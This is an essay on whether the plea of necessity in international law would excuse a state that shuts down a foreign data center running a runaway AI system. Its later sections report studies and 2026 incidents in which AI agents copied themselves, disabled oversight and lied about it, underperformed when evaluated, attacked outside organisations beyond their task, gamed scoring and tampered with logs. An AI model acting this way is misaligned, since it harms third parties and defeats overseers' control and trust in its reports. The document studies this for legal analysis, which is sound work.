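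A would therefore have to show a court evidence that its officials might prefer to keep secret, such as how they traced the intrusions to H and why they believed nobody could stop the system. An assurance from A's intelligence agencies that they had acted in good faith would not be enough.

However, the rule does not give any court jurisdiction. Hungary and Slovakia went to the ICJ by agreement, and the shareholders in Argentina relied on a treaty that allowed arbitration. If A and H have not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, H may have nowhere to bring its claim, and the dispute could end in a settlement, as the *Estai* dispute did.

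### Where A's plea is most likely to fail

Courts are more selective about which interests count as essential than the Danube case suggests. They have readily accepted an interest as essential when a state was protecting the environment or its people's basic needs. In a claim by Suez, an investor in Buenos Aires's water supply, the tribunal acknowledged the importance of the right to water, though it rejected Argentina's plea on other grounds. Tribunals have been more hesitant about customs revenue and have disagreed about whether preventing economic collapse qualifies. A's power grid and waterworks and H's hospitals are the kinds of interests that courts readily accept, but H's banks and tax office may not be.

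Courts have given even less guidance on how to weigh essential interests. In these decisions, the judges never weighed one state's essential interest against another's and explained which should prevail. There is no case A can cite in which a court excused serious harm to another state's essential interest because the alternative was worse, or that H can cite in which a court rejected a measure because of the harm it did abroad even though it had saved many lives.

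A is more likely to lose on the conditions that Hungary and Israel failed to meet. Hungary could have treated its water at greater expense. H could similarly argue that A should have disconnected its own waterworks from the internet and run them by hand. Manton would count such an alternative only if it was feasible and effective. If A's engineers could not run the pumps by hand, or if doing so would have cut off the water, A would have had no real alternative.

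A less drastic measure might also have worked. In 2010 a committee annulled the Enron award, partly because the tribunal had adopted an economist's opinion on the "only way" condition instead of answering the legal question. The committee asked what should happen if an unlawful measure is 90 per cent likely to be 90 per cent effective, while a lawful one is 50 per cent likely to be 60 per cent effective. A could face this choice if H's cloud provider offered to suspend the AI developer's account but could not say whether copies of the system were running under other names.

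The committee did not settle the question. Manton doubts that judges can compare probabilities so precisely and would ask only whether the lawful measure was good enough to protect the interest. Under his approach, A could not choose the shutdown simply because it was more likely to work than suspending the account.

The committee also asked whether a tribunal should judge the options with hindsight or on the information reasonably available at the time. Manton finds that tribunals have generally used hindsight, and he defends the practice because an innocent state should not suffer for another state's mistake. Lahmann criticizes the practice. Under either approach, A's case would be stronger if it had recorded its requests to H, the provider's answers and its attempts to isolate the system before it cut off the site.

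## What states and expert manuals say about digital infrastructure

Courts have not decided whether a country's payment system or tax records are an essential interest. Some governments have partly answered the question in papers on how international law applies to cyber operations. CCDCOE lists eight states whose papers accept the plea of necessity. Some discuss it in one sentence and others in several paragraphs, and only four address the harm a response may do in another country.

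| State | Interests it would protect | Limit on harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | A "vital interest" | No serious harm to a vital interest of the state concerned |
| Netherlands (2019) | Power grid, water supply and banking "certainly" qualify | No serious interference with essential interests of the state owed the obligation, or of the international community |
| Germany (2021) | Depends on the type of infrastructure or the type of harm | None stated |
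| Japan (2021) | Same as Article 25 | Same as Article 25 |
| Norway (2021) | No definition | None stated, but the obligation must have "lesser weight or urgency" |
| Switzerland (2021) | No definition | None stated |
| Sweden (2022) | No definition | None stated |
| Czech Republic (2024) | No definition, but the damage need not be physical | No serious impairment of an essential interest of another state, or of the international community |

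### The interests that governments would protect

The Netherlands went furthest in naming particular services. Its government accepted that the term "essential interest" is open to interpretation, but said the power grid, the water supply and the banking system certainly qualify. It also said that non-physical damage could justify a plea of necessity, giving as examples the loss of virtually the entire internet and severe shocks to the financial markets. Mere inconvenience would not be enough. On this view, A can easily show an essential interest, because the AI system is attacking power grids and waterworks.

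Germany says a state can show that an interest is essential in two ways. It can show how much the country as a whole depends on the infrastructure under attack, or it can point to the harm, since protecting citizens from serious physical injury is always an essential interest, whether or not the target is critical infrastructure. Germany also sets a lower threshold for a grave peril when the interest is more important to the basic functioning of the state. A partial failure of the national grid could therefore be a grave peril even if an equally severe failure of the postal service was not. A large-scale loss of function can be a grave peril even if no one is injured. But Germany warns states not to assume too quickly that an essential interest is at stake.

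Norway's position comes closest to covering A's situation. In its example, an injured state destroys or disrupts an internationally wrongful cyber operation that uses infrastructure in a third country, even though this violates that country's sovereignty. Norway accepts that this may be lawful under certain conditions. A runaway AI system does not quite fit the example, because only a state can commit an internationally wrongful act and there may be no state directing the system. However, Norway's general statement covers any grave and imminent peril, "whether cyber in nature or not", and Lahmann quotes Norway as also saying that the plea of necessity does not require attribution to a state.

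### The symmetry argument

H can use these papers against A, because Article 25 uses the same term for both states' interests. If the Dutch government may break an obligation in order to save its banks, H's banks should also count as an essential interest when a foreign government's shutdown disables them. The argument is strongest when A has published such a paper itself, because A would have to explain why only its own banks are essential. If A has published nothing, H can cite the Dutch paper only as evidence of what a reasonable government considers essential. That would still help H, since the Commission's examples and the court decisions left the status of banks in doubt.

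A could reply that a service may be essential in one country and not in another. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, give the example of a port, which is probably an essential interest for a country that imports most of its food and medicine by sea, but perhaps not for one that brings them in by road. The Dutch government was thinking of Dutch banks, which people in the Netherlands would struggle without. H would have to show that its people depend on the disabled banks to a similar degree. Many countries could show this, so the reply limits the symmetry argument but doesn't defeat it.

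A could also argue that H's loss was too small, because a service can be essential without A having seriously impaired it. If a mere inconvenience is not a grave peril to Dutch banks, a short delay in H's payments should not be a serious impairment either. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 considers a peril grave if it would destroy the interest or make it "largely dysfunctional". By that measure, H would need to show something like a nationwide failure of payments, and two days without access to tax records would not be enough.

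But Article 25 requires the peril to A to be "grave" and the impairment of H's interest only to be "serious", and H can argue that "serious" sets a lower threshold. Arimatsu and Schmitt would also give H the benefit of the doubt, because A is exempting itself from a rule and H may have done nothing wrong. H could borrow Germany's sliding scale, under which a smaller danger can justify action to protect a very important interest, and argue that a smaller loss should count as serious when A harms such an interest. An hour without records in an intensive care unit could then matter more than a day without online banking.

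### Whether any declaration avoids the argument

None of the eight governments claims that its own services are essential while another state's equivalent services are not. France is the most explicit about treating both states' interests alike, because it uses "vital interest" for both the interest it would protect and the interest it must not seriously harm. "Vital" may be narrower than "essential", but the narrower meaning would apply to both interests. Japan adopts the conditions of Article 25, including the limit on harm.

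Germany, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland do not mention the limit in their passages on necessity. They were probably summarizing a rule they expected their readers to know, although A could argue that they left the limit out deliberately. Germany describes the Commission's articles as customary law and introduces the conditions it quotes with "inter alia", so it does not claim to list them all. Sweden refers to strict conditions, Switzerland to narrowly defined exceptions, and Norway to a number of conditions.

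The papers also differ on whose losses count. The Czech government protects the essential interests of "another State", even if the obligation being broken is not owed to that state. T, the third country with tax records in H's cloud region, could therefore rely on its own loss. The Netherlands lists the narrower condition of Article 25, which protects the state towards which the obligation exists. A few paragraphs later, it refers to "another state" and drops the word "serious", so any interference with an essential interest would defeat the plea. The later passage is probably a loose summary, but H could quote it against the Netherlands.

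State positions give only indirect support to B, which is not under attack itself. The Dutch government describes necessity as mainly a way for a state to protect its own interests, and Switzerland refers to a state safeguarding "its essential interests". Germany, Norway, Sweden and the Czech Republic write of "an essential interest" without specifying whose, as does Article 25, which Japan adopts. This wording leaves room for a state to plead necessity when it acts to protect others, but none of these five states says that it may.

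The Dutch, French and Czech papers support treating the limit on harm as a bar more than as something to balance against the benefits, because all three governments make it a condition and allow no exception for very large benefits. Norway's reference to obligations of "lesser weight or urgency" implies a comparison, but between an interest and an obligation, not between two countries' hospitals. The governments may not have considered a case in which people could die on both sides.

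### How much the declarations prove

The eight states are a small share even of those that have published a position. By 2025, 33 states, the African Union and the European Union had done so, according to ComplexDiscovery's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook Guiding Nation States* (2025). Seven of the eight are European and the other is Japan. The United States and China, which host many of the largest AI data centers, are not among them.

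More recent national papers add little on necessity. *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Colombia, 2025) covers self-defence, countermeasures and retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts such as trade restrictions). It leaves out necessity, but does not claim to be exhaustive. South Korea published its position in the same year. A summary in CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* mentions the "necessity of countermeasures", but this only means that an injured state may need them. CCDCOE's list on necessity has no entry for Ireland or Austria, which published their papers in 2023 and 2024, according to Delerue's *States' Discourse on Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2025). A government may have left necessity out because it doubts the plea, or merely because its lawyers chose to write about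 other subjects.

Lahmann recounts that in 1998, while the Commission was still drafting its articles, the British government warned that the plea of necessity "would be open to very serious abuse". The warning was about necessity in general and came long before governments began publishing papers on cyber operations. At a UN working group, Cuba, China, Pakistan and Russia called for new legal instruments on cyberspace, while Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom considered existing law sufficient, Digital Watch reports. China or Russia may therefore resist a plea based on existing rules, although their wish for new instruments does not show that they reject necessity.

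The papers also supply only part of the evidence needed to establish a customary rule, which requires both state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief of states that the law requires or permits the practice. Shin (2025) explains in *National Position of the Republic of Korea on the Application of International* that national declarations can be evidence of that belief. Practice is much harder to find. Schaller (2017), in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, knew of no case in which a state had pleaded necessity in response to a cyber incident. States can also revise the papers. The introduction to a 2021 United Nations compendium of national contributions, including Norway's, describes the work of understanding the law as an "iterative process".

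The governments were writing about hostile cyber operations and did not discuss AI systems that nobody controls, but the interests at stake are similar. People in A need clean water whether a hacker or an AI system is attacking the pumps, and patients in H need their records whatever A's reason for the shutdown. The law does not require a human attacker, since a natural disaster can also create a state of necessity, as Schaller notes. The peril may be harder to prove with an AI system, because a government may have intelligence about a hacker's orders or earlier attacks but no comparable evidence about what an AI system will do next.

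### Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual

Nineteen experts in international law wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) in a drafting process led by CCDCOE, according to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual*. They adopted its rules by consensus and intended them to restate existing law. Rule 26 allows a state to act on a plea of necessity when the act is the "sole means" of protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

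The rule does not limit the harm that the response may do to other states, so an official who read only the rule might not consider harm to the hospital. The experts put that limit in their commentary, where they call it a "key limitation" and apply it to the essential interests of affected states, a phrase broad enough to include T. Schaller sees no substantial difference between Article 25 and the rule read with its commentary. He notes, however, that the Commission wrote that a state may not invoke necessity unless it meets the conditions, while the experts wrote that a state may act when it meets them.

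Schaller also asks whether the limit is customary law. He accepts that the plea itself is customary law, but finds little sign that governments weighed the other side's interests in the older cases the Commission cited. Britain and the United States did not weigh them in the *Caroline* dispute, and neither Russia nor Canada argued that its concern for seals or fish outweighed all other considerations. In 1990 the tribunal in the *Rainbow Warrior* case, between New Zealand and France, noted the "controversial character" of the Commission's draft article. Following Sloane, Schaller traces the comparison of interests to national criminal law and doubts that it can simply be transferred to relations between states.

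If Schaller is right, the necessity plea might excuse A for the harm to H's hospitals, provided the shutdown was the only way to protect A's own people. But he worries that uncertainty about the limit makes it easier for states to act without considering the harm they will cause abroad.

The evidence for the limit has become stronger since he wrote. France, the Netherlands, Japan and the Czech Republic have accepted it in their papers, and none of the other four governments on CCDCOE's list has argued against it. Four papers are not enough to establish a customary rule, even together with the ICJ's 1997 list of conditions, but A would be unwise to base its defence on there being no limit.

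Arimatsu and Schmitt instead defend the bar reading. Schmitt was the general editor of the Tallinn Manual 2.0. They argue that a response that does no serious harm to another state's essential interest needs no further weighing, because the acting state faces a grave peril and so must have more at stake. If the response does cause serious harm, they argue, the plea fails even if the danger to the acting state was "far more significant", because the state bearing the harm may have had no part in the danger. To harm it that badly, the acting state would need grounds for a countermeasure or self-defence.

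Under this approach, A would lose if it prevented thousands of deaths but seriously disrupted H's hospitals for a week. It also leaves little purpose for the Commission's statement that the interest relied on must outweigh all other considerations. If A's interest automatically outweighs a minor harm, and no benefit can excuse a serious one, a court would never need to weigh the interests. Arimatsu and Schmitt cite the Commission's call for a "reasonable assessment of the competing interests", but they use it to decide whether the impairment is serious. A supporter of the balancing reading would say the Commission meant a wider comparison.

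They also infer from the "only way" condition that, if several methods are about equally likely to succeed, a state may use only the one that does the least harm to other states. This rule does not settle cases in which the less harmful method, such as suspending the developer's account, is also much less likely to work.

The experts disagreed about whether necessity can justify a use of force. Some argued that it never can, because force always harms an essential interest of the other state. Others would allow it in limited circumstances, because a state might otherwise have no lawful response to a serious attack by an unknown group. Arimatsu and Schmitt write that permanently disabling a system can count as a use of force even if nothing is physically destroyed. Their view conflicts with the Commission's commentary only if necessity can excuse such an act. A can avoid the dispute by making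 the shutdown reversible.

Timing also affects the comparison. The experts considered a peril imminent if the state was about to lose its last chance to prevent it, even if the harm was further away. A could use this argument if the AI system was about to copy itself to servers in a dozen other countries. Schaller thinks the standard invites abuse and doubts that it is customary law for necessity. He also notes that the further off the harm is, the harder it is to show that it is probable and severe. If A acted early, it would therefore be weighing an uncertain future loss against the definite loss of service in H.

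A might also need B's help because its own engineers cannot shut off the servers. Arimatsu and Schmitt find it unsettled whether B may act at A's request. If necessity makes A's conduct lawful, B should be able to assist. If it only excuses A, B could still be responsible for its own part. Acting at A's request might therefore let B help without pleading an interest of the international community, but B would have to stay within any limits that A set.

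### The UN norm and the label "critical infrastructure"

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on eleven norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. The norms are voluntary, and Colombia's ministry describes them as non-binding. Under norm 13(f), a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches the state's obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs its use in providing services to the public.

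H would cite the norm if the shutdown cut off its hospitals, since they provide that kind of service. But the norm covers only activity that is contrary to a state's legal obligations, and A and H dispute whether the shutdown is. If A's plea of necessity succeeds, A can argue that the norm does not apply, and if the plea fails, A has already broken the law and H does not need the norm. The norm is mainly useful to H as evidence that governments think public services deserve special protection, which supports H's claim that its interest is essential.

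In 2021 a later UN group of experts explained that, under norm 13(c), a state affected by harmful cyber activity should notify the state where the activity originates. Lahmann would normally expect a state to give this notice before taking intrusive measures under a plea of necessity, unless notice would be futile or counterproductive. Even a few hours' warning to H could also give the hospital time to move its records to another region.

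Under norm 13(g), states should protect their own critical infrastructure. Lahmann argues that a state that neglected basic security may have contributed to its own emergency, and so may lose the plea of necessity. The Tallinn experts thought that a mere failure to take precautions does not bar the plea, but Lahmann finds their reasons unclear. A could make a similar complaint about H if the hospital had no copy of its records outside the building. However, Article 25 has no condition about contribution by the state that suffers the harm. At most, a court might attribute part of the loss to the lack of a backup rather than to the shutdown.

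The norms let each state decide what its critical infrastructure is, and several governments have included data centers. The British government designated them critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The European Union's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, lists data center and cloud service providers under one of its "sectors of high criticality". Since 2021, Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act has covered certain data storage and processing assets that serve government bodies or other critical infrastructure.

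These measures were not written for Article 25, and a designation does not settle whether an interest is essential. Arimatsu and Schmitt treat it only as useful evidence of how much a state values the infrastructure. Schaller warns that necessity would probably cease to be exceptional if each state could decide for itself which interests are essential. Both discussions concern states that want to use the plea, but the same reasoning applies to a state that wants to defeat it. Otherwise H could pass a law protecting every data center on its territory, including those running the dangerous AI system, from a necessity plea.

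Agreement among governments that an interest is essential is more persuasive than one state's label. Schaller cites the scholar Sarah Heathcote's view that there must be some consensus on this in the international community. As a partial example, he describes a common definition of critical infrastructure that Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed in 2014. All five included communications, energy, health care, transport and water, but only some also listed banking, government facilities and information technology. He adds that China and Russia would probably define critical infrastructure differently.

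On this evidence, H's hospitals have the strongest claim, its banks have reasonable support and its tax office has somewhat less. The data center matters mainly because of the services that depend on it, and Australia's law similarly covers a data center because of the customers it serves. Still, if H had publicly listed the site as critical, A could hardly say that it had no reason to check whether hospitals were using it.

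## Evidence that AI catastrophe threatens an essential interest

State A can easily show that its people's safety is an essential interest, but it will find it harder to prove that an AI system put that interest in grave and imminent peril.

In the case over the Danube dams, the ICJ found that Hungary had not shown an imminent peril, but it accepted that a peril far in the future could still be imminent if its realization was already "certain and inevitable". State A must therefore show that the catastrophe was close, or that it was bound to happen unless A acted.

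A could present a court with statements by governments and scientists, laboratory test results, and records of several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organizations' systems. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction.

### Whether the whole community shares the interest

Mass loss of life in many countries would concern the international community whatever caused it, so A does not need to show that governments have a settled view of AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reaches a similar result through human rights law, arguing that the right to life obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It criticizes existing regulation for dealing only with narrower matters such as privacy and consumer safety.

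Governments have also begun to treat AI itself as a common concern. The UN Security Council first met on its risks in 2023, when China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse". Mishra (2025), in *AI must not decide humanity's fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure at a council debate in 2025 and insisted that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. He also pointed to a new scientific panel on AI. The panel is the broadest support A could cite, because it was created by the UN General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote. But governments set up scientific panels to find out how serious a danger is, so the panel shows only that they are worried enough to investigate.

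The Security Council returned to the subject on 23 September 2026. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told its members that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. The governments' statements matter more for Article 25. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), France called for an international framework to regulate AI, and Britain's foreign secretary said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. China's ambassador asked for emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. His request also supports A's case on another condition, because it suggests that no adequate international mechanism yet exists for A to use instead of a shutdown.

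The United States disagreed about the remedy. President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, a Reuters story in The Times of Israel. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. Both objections were about who would control AI, and neither implies that an AI catastrophe would not concern other countries.

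That same week the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", a name Trump prefers, and Beijing calls it AI. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue had begun and that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. This is more useful to A than the executives' speeches, because the two leading AI powers, which compete fiercely and disagree about regulation, both accepted that an AI incident in one country could concern the other.

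They have not agreed how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that an AI agent's unauthorized access to systems in either country could be enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do serious damage, whether physical or economic. He gives the example of an AI system that accidentally launches a cyberattack and forces a hospital to shut down. H could cite that example, because if experts regard a hospital shutdown as a model of a serious incident, A will struggle to call the same result minor when its own engineers caused it.

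On this evidence, A or B can reasonably claim that preventing mass death from an AI system is an interest of the international community as a whole, but not that the community wants AI development slowed. Trump has said he will not "stifle" the industry, and other governments that want rules have not agreed on which ones. So a state that disabled a data center because the AI research there was moving too fast would be enforcing a policy the United States rejects. It would have a far better claim if a system in the building were attacking water systems in several countries.

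Altman and Amodei represent companies, not states, but they are useful to A as witnesses because they know their own products. A court would also take into account their commercial interest in those products.

### What scientists say about the danger

In the most widely supported scientific assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control". They use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Their conclusion makes the report difficult for the acting state to rely on.

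More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel. The published list of nominating governments includes China but not the United States. The governments did not adopt the findings, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views. So A could not present the report as an admission by H, even if H had nominated a panel member.

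According to Bengio and colleagues, humans would lose control of an AI system only if it had the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. They found each of these to some degree, but never all together. Agents at the time lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Some experts nonetheless think human extinction is plausible. Others think catastrophe is implausible because they believe AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour.

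The Commission allowed for disagreement among experts about specific matters, such as whether a particular dam is safe. The AI researchers disagree about a whole technology, including systems that nobody has built. A court could accept that both camps are reasonable and still not know whether the servers in H are dangerous.

The evidence in the February report also stops at December 2025, and the technology has changed a good deal since. Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, described systems that complete AI research tasks that would take an expert hours or days. H might cite *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, which still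 describes current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control. However, the Consensus cites the February report for this, so a court should count the two as one finding. H's lawyers would certainly also quote the Consensus's description of assessing this risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

Yoshua Bengio would be a difficult witness for both sides. He chaired the February report, and in September he told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent". H would ask him which statement he stood by. He could answer that the report gives the views of a large group and that the July incidents came after it. He was also addressing diplomats, who would take "imminent" in its everyday sense. A court would not treat his use of the word as settling whether the legal test was met.

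### A forecast and its arithmetic

Chan and colleagues present the most detailed recent argument that AI could become dangerous quickly. The group of 22 includes the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They examine an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research, build better successors, and compress years of progress into months or less.

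Their argument depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. This is how strongly progress responds to additional research labour, divided by how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, each improvement in AI also adds to the research workforce. Progress then accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra labour more than makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, and fades if *r* is below 1.

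Earlier research on three areas of AI gave central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying numbers and calculate that each doubling in the quality of AI software would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

The paper acknowledges that these estimates are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range for *r* extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38, so the data do not rule out that progress would fade. The calculation also assumes that AI has taken over all of the research and that shortages of computing power or data do not slow progress. The paper concludes that AI's contribution to research has not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

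An intelligence explosion would also not be a catastrophe in itself. Chan and colleagues think it could bring medical cures years earlier but also increase the danger of losing control. It would cause mass loss of life only if the faster progress produced a system that escaped human control and then did enormous harm. A cannot call an outcome that depends on so many uncertain steps "certain and inevitable", and nobody can currently say that it is close. If A disabled a research data center based on this forecast alone, its plea would fail for the same reason as Hungary's.

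Fear of a rival's progress would be a weaker basis for the plea. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might act pre-emptively. Such a rival would fear H's government rather than a system that had escaped everyone's control, so its argument would be close to Germany's in 1914.

They recommend that governments, data center operators and AI companies work out incident procedures in advance, including ways to pause particular AI workloads. This could also count against A, because if H had such a procedure, A would have to ask H to use it before cutting off the building.

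Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists do not agree on the probability of human extinction from AI, only that it is above zero. They think this is enough to create a duty to regulate, because under the precautionary principle a state should not postpone preventive measures for lack of certainty when the harm could be irreversible. They cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as nuclear war. Precaution is a sensible basis for a state to regulate its own companies, but it does not apply under Article 25, because Crawford decided against including it there.

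Their argument might even harm A's case. If every state had a duty to regulate dangerous AI, H could ask what A had done about its own developers and argue that A had contributed to the emergency.

### What laboratory tests can prove

Tests provide evidence from observed behaviour rather than opinion, although under conditions that the testers choose. An AI system would be hard to stop if it could self-replicate, meaning copy itself to new machines and keep running there. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o on the skills involved. Bengio and colleagues report that both performed well at obtaining computing power but less consistently at other steps. They add that models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to open a cloud account.

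Both models are now old, and a court would want results for the system that A disabled. Even a strong result would show only what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which researchers presented files to a model as its own code and gave it the opportunity to copy them to new servers, which it did. In the same study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. H could reply that the researchers had created the conditions for this behavior and that nobody had done so in its data center.

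H can rely less on tests that a system passes. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognize when someone is evaluating them, and that in some experiments models scored lower than usual after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed until a system is deployed. If H answered A's warning with a clean test report, A could fairly reply that the report did not settle whether the system was dangerous.

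In July 2026, AISI obtained more troubling results by accident. It was running a cyber evaluation in which agents attack a simulated network, and it had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the evaluation 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations outside the test.

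The rates differed sharply between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, which occurred in nine of the 43 runs it took part in, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, both in one of the 35 runs it took part in. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they are not independent of one another.

The activity began on 25 July and AISI noticed it on 28 July. Its staff then stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. The most serious attempt targeted a public software project and failed because a volunteer maintainer rejected the agent's contribution. AISI has found no resulting harm.

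AISI warns against drawing too much from the results. It had given the agents the internet access they used, so they did not break out of their test environment, and the public cannot buy the models in that configuration. In some runs a faulty instruction led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that its targets were real, and it cannot say how likely such behaviour is outside a test.

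If H argued that AI agents attack outsiders only when someone tells them to, A could cite the figure of 10 out of 122, a government's own record that they sometimes do so without being told. A court should not read that figure as the probability that an AI system will attack outsiders, still less as the probability of a catastrophe. AISI also thought that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on human vigilance, so a more capable agent might succeed against a less careful volunteer.

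### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents in the evaluation at roughly 1,200, and VOA, citing Reuters, reports that nearly 700 took part in the attack. The agents coordinated even though they had been instructed to work separately.

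OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the Security Council that his company had used AI to defend itself, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council* (2026). He also asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing resources to build defences and for the details of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

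The incident is the best evidence A has that a developer can lose track of its own system. OpenAI discovered the source of the attack nine days after it began. But OpenAI could stop its agents once it knew, so it had not lost control in the sense that matters here. If the agents had spent those nine days attacking a power grid in A, A's engineers might have traced the traffic to OpenAI's servers before OpenAI noticed. A could then have telephoned OpenAI, which would have done less harm than cutting off a data center. The incident therefore strengthens A's claim that the danger is real but weakens its claim that a shutdown would be the only way to stop it.

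METR, a research organization that investigated the incident, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. They did not set out to hurt anyone. This finding is mixed for A. An agent that causes harm as a side effect may be as dangerous as one that intends it, but the harm is harder to predict. The agents entered systems that held software and data, and access to such systems does not by itself endanger a population.

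Australia later announced that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. The breach would help A show that AI agents can reach government systems, including those of health services. It would not show that patients were in danger, because unauthorized access to health data violates privacy but does not necessarily interrupt treatment.

Anthropic also investigated its own evaluations. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and that code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. Some of these breaches went unreported for about three months. The delay again matters because a developer that learns of a breach that late could not have answered a call from A in time.

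A court has good reason to accept that the incidents happened. Hugging Face confirmed that it had been attacked, Australia's government reported its own breach, and AISI has no product to sell. OpenAI (2026) also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done, and worked with METR and Redwood Research on an outside assessment of their behaviour. A court might be more careful with a developer's claims about how capable its model was. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, complained about the tone of OpenAI's first disclosure, telling Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

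The incidents share features that limit what A can prove with them. Those at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI began in evaluations of hacking ability, often with safeguards reduced. The operators were able to end the activity they had found, and no state had to enter another state's territory to stop it. Under the standard that Hungary failed to meet, the incidents establish that AI agents can attack strangers without instructions to do so, but not that an AI catastrophe is close. They would not have justified A in disabling a data center running some other AI system.

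### Evidence about one system

A's case becomes much stronger when its evidence concerns the system it disabled. The three conditions that Bengio and colleagues list for loss of control (capability, propensity and opportunity) can serve as a guide, because for a single system they become questions of fact. An AI system inside A's waterworks has shown capability and opportunity. If it keeps returning after A's engineers remove it, its propensity is hard to dispute.

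A would first need to connect the attack to the data center, since shutting down the wrong one would protect nobody. This can be hard. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took until 20 July to identify its own agents, even with full access to its own records, and A would be working from outside. Its most persuasive evidence would be network records that show commands reaching the waterworks from particular servers in H, preferably matched by the cloud provider's own logs.

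The agents at Hugging Face also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A court could not assume that logs kept on the same servers as the AI system were complete. Records from the victim, such as the waterworks' own monitoring, would be harder for the system to alter, as would copies that an outside body received during the attack.

A would then have to show that nobody could stop the system by ordinary means. The incidents of 2026 weaken A's case, because in the best documented ones the operator's staff ended the problem. A's best rebuttal would be evidence that ordinary measures failed in this case, such as a shutdown command from the developer that had no effect, or the system resuming under another account after the provider closed the first. If A never asked the developer, it can only speculate about what the developer could have done.

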